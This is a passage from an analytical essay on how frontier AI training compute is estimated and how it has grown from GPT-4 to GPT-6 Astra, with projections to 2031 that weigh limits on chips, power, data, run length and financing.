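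Training the teacher itself would take far more compute than either figure. At 20 trillion tokens it would take 2.4e25 FLOP, 200 times the compute used to train the student on the teacher's data. Adding this to every student's total would count the same operations repeatedly, so it is better to count it only in the teacher's total. The compute used to generate the data belongs in the developer's R&D compute, and an analyst can list it beside the student's training compute where it is known.

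Published totals often omit these costs. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of one of its R1 models, but its cost table has no line for R1. The table's $5.6 million total also excludes earlier research and experiments. A student model may therefore perform much better than its own training compute would suggest. A forecaster who mistakes this for an efficiency gain could overestimate what a developer without a strong teacher model can do with the same compute.

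When a developer continues training an existing model, however, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train the original model, because its parameters became part of the new one.

### Models whose developers disclose little

For most leading closed models, analysts don't have all the inputs for either formula, so they have to use indirect evidence, as with GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the Grok models.

The best evidence of a training run's compute is usually a known cluster. An analyst who knows the type and number of chips and roughly when the run took place only has to assume the utilization and the lost time.

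Compute can also be estimated from spending, though less directly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates costs from the hardware, utilization and training time, and the same calculation can be reversed. At $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 50 million H100-hours, or 7.1e25 FLOP at 40% of the 16-bit peak. Prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour give estimates from 9.5e25 down to 4.7e25 FLOP. The larger risk is that a reported sum may cover all R&D compute, which for OpenAI in 2024 was about ten times the compute used in its final training runs.

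Analysts can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores and training compute of known models, then finds the compute that matches an unknown model's score. It checks the method by holding out some of the results. For leading models of 2024, it used only reference models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because a model trained with better methods or a strong teacher model would otherwise seem to have used more compute than it did. These estimates assume a link between compute and performance, so they cannot be evidence for it, and Epoch AI advises excluding them from studies of that link.

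How fast a company serves a model gives a hint about its size, because the chips have to read the active parameters for each token. Eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second, so at 100 tokens per second for one user, they can read at most 270 billion one-byte parameters per token. But outsiders rarely know how many chips serve a model, and developers can get around this limit. Beam, for example, comes with a small second model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check.

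Price is a weaker clue because it includes an unknown profit margin. If the margin could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, the cost of serving a token is uncertain by a factor of 3.5. Even if we knew the exact number of active parameters, we would still need the number of training tokens to calculate the operation count. With 270 billion active parameters, the run would take 1.6e25 FLOP for 10 trillion training tokens and 6.5e25 for 40 trillion.

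Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence levels, each with a 90% interval. The last column converts the possible error into time, assuming training compute grows 5x a year.

| Level | Typical basis | Possible error either way | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported figures, or only utilization assumed | 3× | 8 months |
| Likely | Further details ambiguous | 10× | 17 months |
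| Speculative | Hardware and duration mostly assumed | 31× | 26 months |

GPT-4 is in the lowest category because its estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration. Taken literally, the interval around 2e25 FLOP runs from about 6e23 to 6e26. The top of that range is unrealistic, because if OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s, as the estimated power draw suggests, it would have needed over six years at 40% utilization to reach 6e26 FLOP, but only about 74 days to reach 2e25. Epoch AI's intervals apply to whole categories of models, and information about a particular cluster can narrow them considerably.

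## How the largest training runs have grown since 2023

The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5e26 FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4. Most of the figures and precision ratings in the table come from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
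| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Reports of hardware and duration; low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Hardware details and benchmark scores; low |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | Benchmark scores; low |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | Benchmark scores; low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and tokens; high |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | xAI's statements about chips and time; high |
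| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.6e26 (1.2e26 to 5.6e26) | Estimated chips and duration, at 40% utilization |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5e26 | Scaled up from Grok 3, using vague statements by xAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | No figure | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No figure | OpenAI states only that it used over 100,000 GPUs |

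Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 a training compute of 6.4e25 FLOP, a figure apparently inferred from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average and by up to 5 in bad cases. The table instead uses Epoch AI's ranges for the number of H100s and the length of the run, as did the earlier cost estimate. If the resulting figure of 2.6e26 FLOP is right, GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were typical of a model trained with about a quarter as much compute.

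The figure for Grok 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knows about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. To reach 5e26 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to run at 57% of its 16-bit peak, above the usual 30–50%. At 40%, the run would total 3.5e26 FLOP, less than the estimate for Grok 3. xAI may have done part of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision, or the estimate of either H100-hours or total FLOP may be wrong.

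There is no comparable estimate for the closed models of 2026. On September 22, 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. None of the short analyses on its data insights page from mid-September to mid-November is about the compute of a particular 2026 model, and neither are the later items in its *Our latest work*, which runs to early December.

The record for training compute has grown in steps. No 2024 model with a compute estimate exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and then Grok 3 used nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP.

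### The fivefold annual trend

Epoch AI's growth rate of 5x a year is based on language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out, so it can differ from the growth of the single largest run. The rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to these models on a logarithmic chart, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Including the top five makes the trend less sensitive to one unusual run, but the group leaves out models whose compute no one can estimate.

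The record for training compute grew at the same rate for a while. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 22 times as much compute, a growth rate of 5.0x a year. Grok 4 used little more compute than Grok 3, so growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was 3.9x a year.

If training compute for the largest run had kept growing 5x a year after GPT-4, the largest run for a model released by September 2026 would have used about 6e27 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year gives 2.7e27 FLOP, and 6x gives 1.1e28. All three figures are several times the compute of any known run. Epoch AI repeated the 5x figure in November 2026, but the largest run it knew of was over a year old by then, so the figure mainly reflects growth up to mid-2025.

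### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can grow because the developer uses more chips, trains for longer or buys faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for models that ranked among the ten largest of any kind since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
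| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, Epoch AI uses their logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the growth. The logarithm of 1.69, the factor for the number of chips, is about 40% of the sum of the three, so more chips account for about 40% of the growth.

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The two figures differ because many models lack data on at least one factor. For models with data on all three, the combined growth is 4.3x a year, not significantly different from 4.2x.

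These shares do not apply exactly to the 5x trend, which covers only the five largest language models. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the five largest models of any kind, the share from additional chips rose to 48%. Epoch AI also found that training time for large language models has grown by 1.4x a year since 2020. Economic limits on the length of a run may soon end that trend.

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 24 times as much compute as training GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes to SemiAnalysis. That is about 57 million chip-hours. Grok 4 used 4.3 times as many, on H100s, which are 3.2 times as fast as A100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Together these account for a 14-fold increase. The remaining factor of 1.7 may partly be an error in the estimates,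 and the rest would have to come from higher utilization or 8-bit arithmetic.

### The cost of a run

According to Epoch AI's trends page, training costs are growing 3.5x a year. This fits the other trends, because if compute grows 5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, costs would grow about 3.4x a year.

Other cost figures differ partly because they measure something else. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* gives growth of about 3x a year in the purchase price of the cluster. This can grow more slowly than rental cost, because a longer run adds to the rental cost of a model but not to the purchase price of the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* has an older figure of 2.4x a year, which Epoch AI has not reconciled with the newer one. Over three years, costs would grow 43-fold at 3.5x a year and 14-fold at 2.4x.

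Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million using two methods. One multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. The other spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added the cost of electricity. The two results agree, but both use the same number of H100-hours, so an error in that number would affect both.

### What the H100 clusters delivered

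OpenAI's model names had created large expectations for GPT-5. Training compute had risen about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, and another such increase would have put GPT-5 at around 2e27 FLOP. Many people expected the model as early as November 2023.

The H100 clusters were too small for a 100-fold increase over GPT-4. The earlier example, a 100-day run on 100,000 H100s, would use only about 16 times as much compute as GPT-4. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 100-fold increase would take 800,000 H100s running for months. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Even a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 H100s, which would have taken almost five months at 40% utilization. He thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use about half its GPUs for one run, because it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

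The clusters delivered roughly as many operations as could be expected. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 used about 12 times as much. But GPT-4.5's performance disappointed many people. According to You, OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about a seventh as much compute as GPT-4.5, if the estimates in the table are right.

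GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, so a model can follow them and still be worse at coding than a rival with better post-training, or too expensive for most customers. Lockwood therefore goes too far in considering GPT-4.5 a nail in the coffin for scaling laws.

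Grok 4 had a similar problem. Transformer reports that the model did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms by spending more on compute.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first whole-numbered GPT to use less than the model before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute but lacked the time to apply it at full scale.

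Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it added far less to the total compute because post-training started from such a small base.

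In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. If the new methods let it reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, pretraining spending falls to $20 million and the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate. It is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

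This explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because the experiments would have taken too much time and compute. In post-training, the model has to attempt many tasks, and each attempt takes longer and uses more compute with a larger model. Developers also need to try different training setups and create suitable tasks, which would have delayed the release.

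OpenAI was under time pressure because Anthropic's models had been better at coding for a while and customers had been waiting for GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on outside inference about OpenAI's decisions. At the time, post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would no longer be a small increase, because it would double the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs and that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which we can check.

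### The largest models and the best models

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used less than three times its training compute. A threefold increase over that period is growth of only 1.6x a year, while growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56.

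The evidence for this gap is better for some models than for others. In a message reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The message supports Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP, or 1.6 times GPT-4's compute. But Epoch AI lists no compute figure for o3, only a judgment that the model exceeded 1e25 FLOP.

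Several of the other estimates come from benchmark scores, which can overstate the compute of efficiently trained models, so the gap between the largest and the best models may have been even wider.

Forecasters therefore cannot assume that the best model at a given date is on the 5x trend. From 2023 to 2025, anyone who assumed this would have overestimated the compute of most leading models, and might have concluded that a capability required far more compute than it did.

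### Had pretraining stalled or only paused?

In the autumn of 2024, news reports claimed that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger pretraining runs. One interpretation in 2025 was that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 confirmed this, and that developers therefore had little reason to return to much larger runs.

The other reading was that pretraining had only paused, because developers were short of chips and post-training offered gains for less compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was on hold until each further gain from reasoning methods needed a large multiple of compute. On this reading, larger runs would resume once post-training gains took more compute and new data centers opened. A similar disagreement had arisen in 2021, when Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled after GPT-3, but growth then resumed.

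OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reports that Nvidia's chief executive gave a similar number and identified the chips as Grace Blackwell. The article calls the 100,000 units server racks, but that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, more than twice as many Blackwell GPUs as Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

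If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was correct. This suggests that OpenAI had not lost interest in larger runs altogether. But it's unclear whether pretraining is growing again, because OpenAI did not disclose how it divided the compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss internal details when asked whether Astra came from a new pretraining run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without giving amounts.

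Anything beyond these statements is inferred by outsiders, but the number of GPUs allows a rough calculation. 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, at 2.53 H100e each, are equivalent to 253,000 H100e, close to the earlier estimate of 260,000 that OpenAI could have given to one run at the end of 2025. They would perform 8.6e26 operations in 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4 and would mean the record had grown 2.9x a year since GPT-4. At 20% utilization, which is closer to what Reflection achieved with Beam, the total would be 4.3e26.

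The 5x trend implies a training run of 6e27 FLOP for September 2026. The same GPUs would have needed almost two years to reach that at 40% of their 16-bit peak, or about one year at 40% of their 8-bit peak. Finishing in 100 days in 16-bit would have taken about 1.75 million H100e, more than the largest known site had in November. OpenAI may have used well over 100,000 GPUs, but it would have needed several times as many to stay on trend. The largest runs have probably grown by less than 5x a year since early 2025, even if OpenAI has returned to larger runs. Slower growth also fits what You expected, as reported by Transformer in 2025: that no pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

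Astra was trained on the largest known cluster for a single run, and in September 2026 it also had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It scored 166 points, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering benchmarks. Without a compute estimate for Claude Fable 5.1, we cannot tell whether Astra needed a larger run to reach a similar level.

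Claude Mythos is weaker evidence about compute. Anthropic reported a large increase in capabilities for Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it for that reason. A larger pretraining run could have produced that increase, but so could better post-training or data, as GPT-5 showed. Citing the model's strength as proof that pretraining still works would therefore be circular.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a new release involved new pretraining. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining run with Opus 4. This is only a guess, but if it is right, all of the improvement between them came from later training.

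Grok 5 may be the next test of the 5x trend. In a passage of its May 2026 filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX wrote that it was training the model at Colossus 2, but the passage gives no compute figure. In April the site had about 490 megawatts of working equipment, or roughly 580,000 H100e. If all of it had trained Grok 5 for 100 days at 40% utilization, the run would have reached 2e27 FLOP. That would be four times the estimate for Grok 4 but a third of the 5x trend's value for September. The site grew quickly after April, so a longer run could use more compute, but SpaceX had agreed to rent part of its capacity to Anthropic.

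## How to project training compute over the next years

A forecaster can project training compute in two ways. The simpler way is to take the compute used in the largest recent run and multiply it by an annual growth factor for each year ahead. The other is to estimate the chips, power, money, data and time available for a future run, then calculate how large a run the scarcest of them would allow.

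Projections that extend the trend depend heavily on the starting point. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, growth of 5x a year gives about 8e28 FLOP in September 2028. Starting from the rough estimate of 8.6e26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the same rate gives only 2.2e28 FLOP by that date. Both projections assume that everything a training run needs will keep up with the trend.

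### Growth rates that cannot all continue

Training compute has grown 5x a year, the largest data center 3.3x, and the total computing power of new chips sold 2.5x. If these rates held for three more years, training compute would grow 125-fold, the largest data center 36-fold, and the computing power of new chips sold 16-fold.

Longer training runs explain most of the gap between the growth in compute per run and the growth in site capacity. If training time grows 1.4x a year, as Epoch AI measured for large language models, a site that grows 3.3x a year can deliver 4.6x as much compute to a run each year. Better utilization, a larger share of the site or links to other sites could supply the remaining 8% a year. The match may be partly coincidence, because the trend for runs starts in 2020 and the trend for sites starts in August 2024.

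### Why very long runs do not pay

A developer that starts a training run commits to the chips and methods available at the time, though waiting a few months would give it better ones. If the release date is fixed, a longer run has more time to compute but has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods.

If progress in chips and algorithms multiplies what a dollar of training achieves by *G* each year, a run of *L* years achieves an amount proportional to *L* ÷ *G*^*L*, which is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *G*. Epoch AI's median inputs are 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for chip performance per dollar, so *G* is 4.05. The best length is therefore 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. If algorithms improved 2x a year, the best length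 would be 12 months, and at 6x a year it would be less than 6 months.

This is a soft limit. By the same formula, a 6-month run and a 12-month run each achieve 94% as much as an 8.6-month run. Extending a run from 6 to 8.6 months takes 43% more chip time for a gain of 6%, so a developer with other uses for its chips would probably stop well before 8.6 months.

If the trend continues, training runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval is August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4.5's run lasted about four months, taking the midpoint of the estimates. Growth of 1.4x a year from its release would bring runs to six months in spring 2026 and 8.6 months also in May 2027.

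An earlier version of the argument also included budget growth, since a developer that waits can afford more chips. If budgets grew 2.5x a year, the best length for a training run would fall to about five months. Epoch AI now leaves out budget growth because developers can add chips during a run.

Once runs stop getting longer, training compute at a single site can grow only about 3.3x a year. To stay at 5x, developers would have to build sites faster or train across several of them.

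### The share of the world's chips that one run needs

The world's chip supply is a more distant limit. The 16 million H100e that were probably operating at the end of 2025 could deliver the following in a year of 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization:

16 million × 9.89e14 × 0.40 × 3.16e7 seconds ≈ 2.0e29 FLOP

A run the size of Grok 4's takes 0.25% of that. If runs grow 5x a year and the chip stock 2.5x, the share doubles every year and reaches 10% after a little over five years, around early 2031. Such a run, spread over 8.6 months, would occupy 14% of the world's chips, about the share OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

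A developer would have to change how it divides its chips long before that. OpenAI's estimated 260,000 H100e for one run were 1.6% of the world's operating compute. In 8.6 months, they could deliver about 1.2% of the world's output for a year. On the same trends, the largest run would need that share in early 2028. After that, the developer would have to give the run a larger share of its fleet or acquire a larger share of the world's chips.

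The second option has limits too. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

All of this depends on runs growing 5x a year. If the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the record for training compute has grown 2.9x a year since GPT-4. At that rate, it would take about 25 years for a run to need a tenth of the world's yearly output.

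### Epoch AI's 2024 model of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, is the best-known attempt to model the limits. It estimates the 2030 supply of power, chips and data, works out how much of each a single developer could put into a run, and converts the result into FLOP. It also estimates how large a run could get before unavoidable hardware delays kept it from finishing on time.

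| Limit in 2030 | Available to one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Runs of up to about nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Taking the limits together, the study concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would limit training runs first, followed by chips.

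A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large as the one for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts of power. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

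Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centers to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts. That is enough power, but only if the company can link many sites.

The study projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In its median estimate, a single training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

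Data is the least certain of the limits. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute well, that is enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5e28 FLOP. Images and video could increase the stock, but nobody knows how many tokens of text a picture is worth, and the study's guesses range from 2 to 290. The study left out text written by AI models, which might remove the limit while roughly doubling the compute required.

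Latency matters because some steps in training must happen one after another. Each batch passes through every layer forward and backward, and each layer involves short delays that extra chips cannot remove. Larger batches mean fewer passes, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. The study found that with batches of 60 million tokens, these delays become a problem only for training runs well above 2e29 FLOP.

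### What has changed since 2024

The study's projection starts with a largest run of about 5e25 FLOP in mid-2024 and grows 4x a year. It reaches 8e26 FLOP by August 2026, close to the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. So the largest runs may still be on course for 2e29 FLOP in 2030, even though they are far below a trend of 5x a year from GPT-4. Reaching 2e29 by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 3.6x a year from Astra's estimated size.

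Power for AI has grown faster than the study forecast. Its projection of 30 gigawatts for American AI data centers implies about 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic alone would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, although some of that capacity is abroad.

The study's weakest assumption now looks like the share of AI chips that one training run can use. Its central value was 26% of all AI compute, based on Google's large holdings and the expectation that a growing developer would use 80% of its chips for training. But Google rents many of its chips to others, and serving users takes far more compute than the study assumed. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes AI power use as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If a run got 2% of all AI compute, which is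 close to the share OpenAI could have given its largest run at the end of 2025, the study's median chip supply would support 7e28 FLOP instead of 9e29, and chips would limit training more than power would.

Epoch AI has nevertheless kept its main conclusion. Its broader follow-up, *AI in 2030*, argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue to 2030. It says the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

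### Sites planned through 2028

A forecaster can project training compute for the next two years by looking at data center construction sites. The table lists planned sites at least as large as Colossus 2, which was the largest in November 2026 with 1.5 million H100e. It gives the sizes and dates that Epoch AI expected in June.

| Site | Company | H100e | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
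| Abilene expansion | Microsoft | 1.5 million | November 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | Not identified | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | G42, for OpenAI | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1.7 million | March 2028 |

The record is therefore likely to barely grow until autumn 2027 and then more than double within a few months. Epoch AI describes this jump as a return to trend, but extending its 3.3x trend line to January 2028 gives over 5 million H100e, well above what it expects for Hyperion. It also warns that planned dates are more likely to be delayed than brought forward, and that the record is unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028.

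With these plans, we can compare the two ways of projecting for a model released in late 2028. If Meta used all of Hyperion for 8.6 months at 40% of its 16-bit peak, the run would reach 3.3e28 FLOP. Using half the site for 150 days is more realistic and would give 9.5e27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs, for example, would have been about all of OpenAI's Abilene site in March 2026 and half of it by late May. Efficient 8-bit training might double these figures, and utilization of 20% would halve them.

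The higher of the two trend projections, 8e28, would need more than twice the compute of the whole site running for 8.6 months. The lower one, 2.2e28, is possible but would take most of the site for most of that time. For forecasts up to 2028, I would therefore give the planned sites more weight than the trend, and put the largest run of 2028 nearer 1e28 than 1e29. This could be wrong, mainly if developers learn to train across several large sites. The list of sites is too incomplete to be much use beyond 2028, because companies have not yet started on many that will matter.

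### Memory, electricity and money

Planned data centers still need parts. In the blog post *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson reports that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory instead, but the two types compete for the same factory capacity, and much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory in 2024 came from production lines that had made ordinary memory. Alderson thinks shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers cause most data center delays, and that investors' doubts cause few of them. This is his interpretation of the news, without a count of delays to support it.

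Electricity supply is hard to expand quickly because the grid grows slowly. Epoch AI found that new transmission lines in the United States take about 10 years, connecting a new power plant has recently taken about five, and getting transformers can take up to two. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so a developer can save time by generating its own power, as SpaceXAI did for Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated that building the power supply would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Developers that can afford the chips could probably afford the power too, if they plan three to five years ahead.

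Whether they can afford the chips is more doubtful. The growth in chip sales has two sources. Spending by the large cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before:

1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

If spending stopped growing after 2026, new compute would therefore still grow by about 1.5x a year. Given the earlier projections of 33 million H100e sold in 2026 and a stock of just over 50 million, the stock would nearly double in 2027. But if developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips, 4x annual growth in training compute would require spending to grow about 2.7x a year. AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

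The cloud companies are already spending almost as much as their own income can cover. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To spend more than their cash flow, companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

Analysts disagree about how soon financing will slow construction. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, the 6 gigawatts needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP would cost $300 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two views are compatible if investors are willing to fund the sites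 planned for 2027 and 2028 but not a further tripling after that.

### A projection to 2031 and the case for a slowdown

In 2026, an independent analyst projected how these limits might affect pretraining. The analyst estimated how much electric power a leading developer could give to one run, converted that into a number of chips of the generation then in use, and assumed three months of training at 40% of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput.

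| Model year | Power for the run | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 megawatts | 2.1e25 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 50 megawatts | 2e26 | At most 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 150 megawatts | 6e26 | 7 trillion |
| 2026 | 300 megawatts | 1.3e27 | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 6e27 | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2e28 | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts | 8e28 | 650 trillion |
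| 2030 | 7 gigawatts | 1e29 | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts | 2.2e29 | 1,400 trillion |

The parameter counts reflect how developers serve models, because a model has to fit in the memory of closely linked chips to run quickly. A server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so in 2024 developers could not serve a model as large as their training compute justified. A rack of GB200s has about 14 terabytes, which largely removed that limit. From 2028, according to the projection, training compute itself limits model size.

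The projection of 240 trillion parameters in 2028 assumes mixture-of-experts models that use about a thirtieth of their parameters for each token, compared with an eighth in 2026. Active parameters therefore grow more slowly than the total, increasing only sixfold over those two years.

In this projection, training compute grows about 4x a year until 2028, then 2.2x a year until 2031. The leading developers' total power grows from 1–2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 10 at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2030. The projection also assumes 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, which run out in 2027, so later models have to train on the same data repeatedly, up to about four times by 2031. The analyst estimates that models would improve about a third less from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028, even though the later period is a year longer.

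I find the direction of this forecast more convincing than its numbers. Growth in power has to slow eventually, because developers cannot keep increasing their share of the world's chips. But assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak is optimistic. DeepSeek-V3 reached 17%, which would cut every total from 2024 on by more than half. A single run in 2028 would also need three gigawatts, about what all of Hyperion would draw if its chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, so it would take up nearly all of the largest site or several smaller ones.

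Readers have mainly questioned the projection's treatment of data. Developers may have much more than 200 trillion tokens if they can use video or the code that customers write with their models. But there is some evidence that larger models need more tokens per parameter than the projection assumes, which would make the data shortage worse. The analyst also accepts that a new algorithm could make the forecast wrong at any time.

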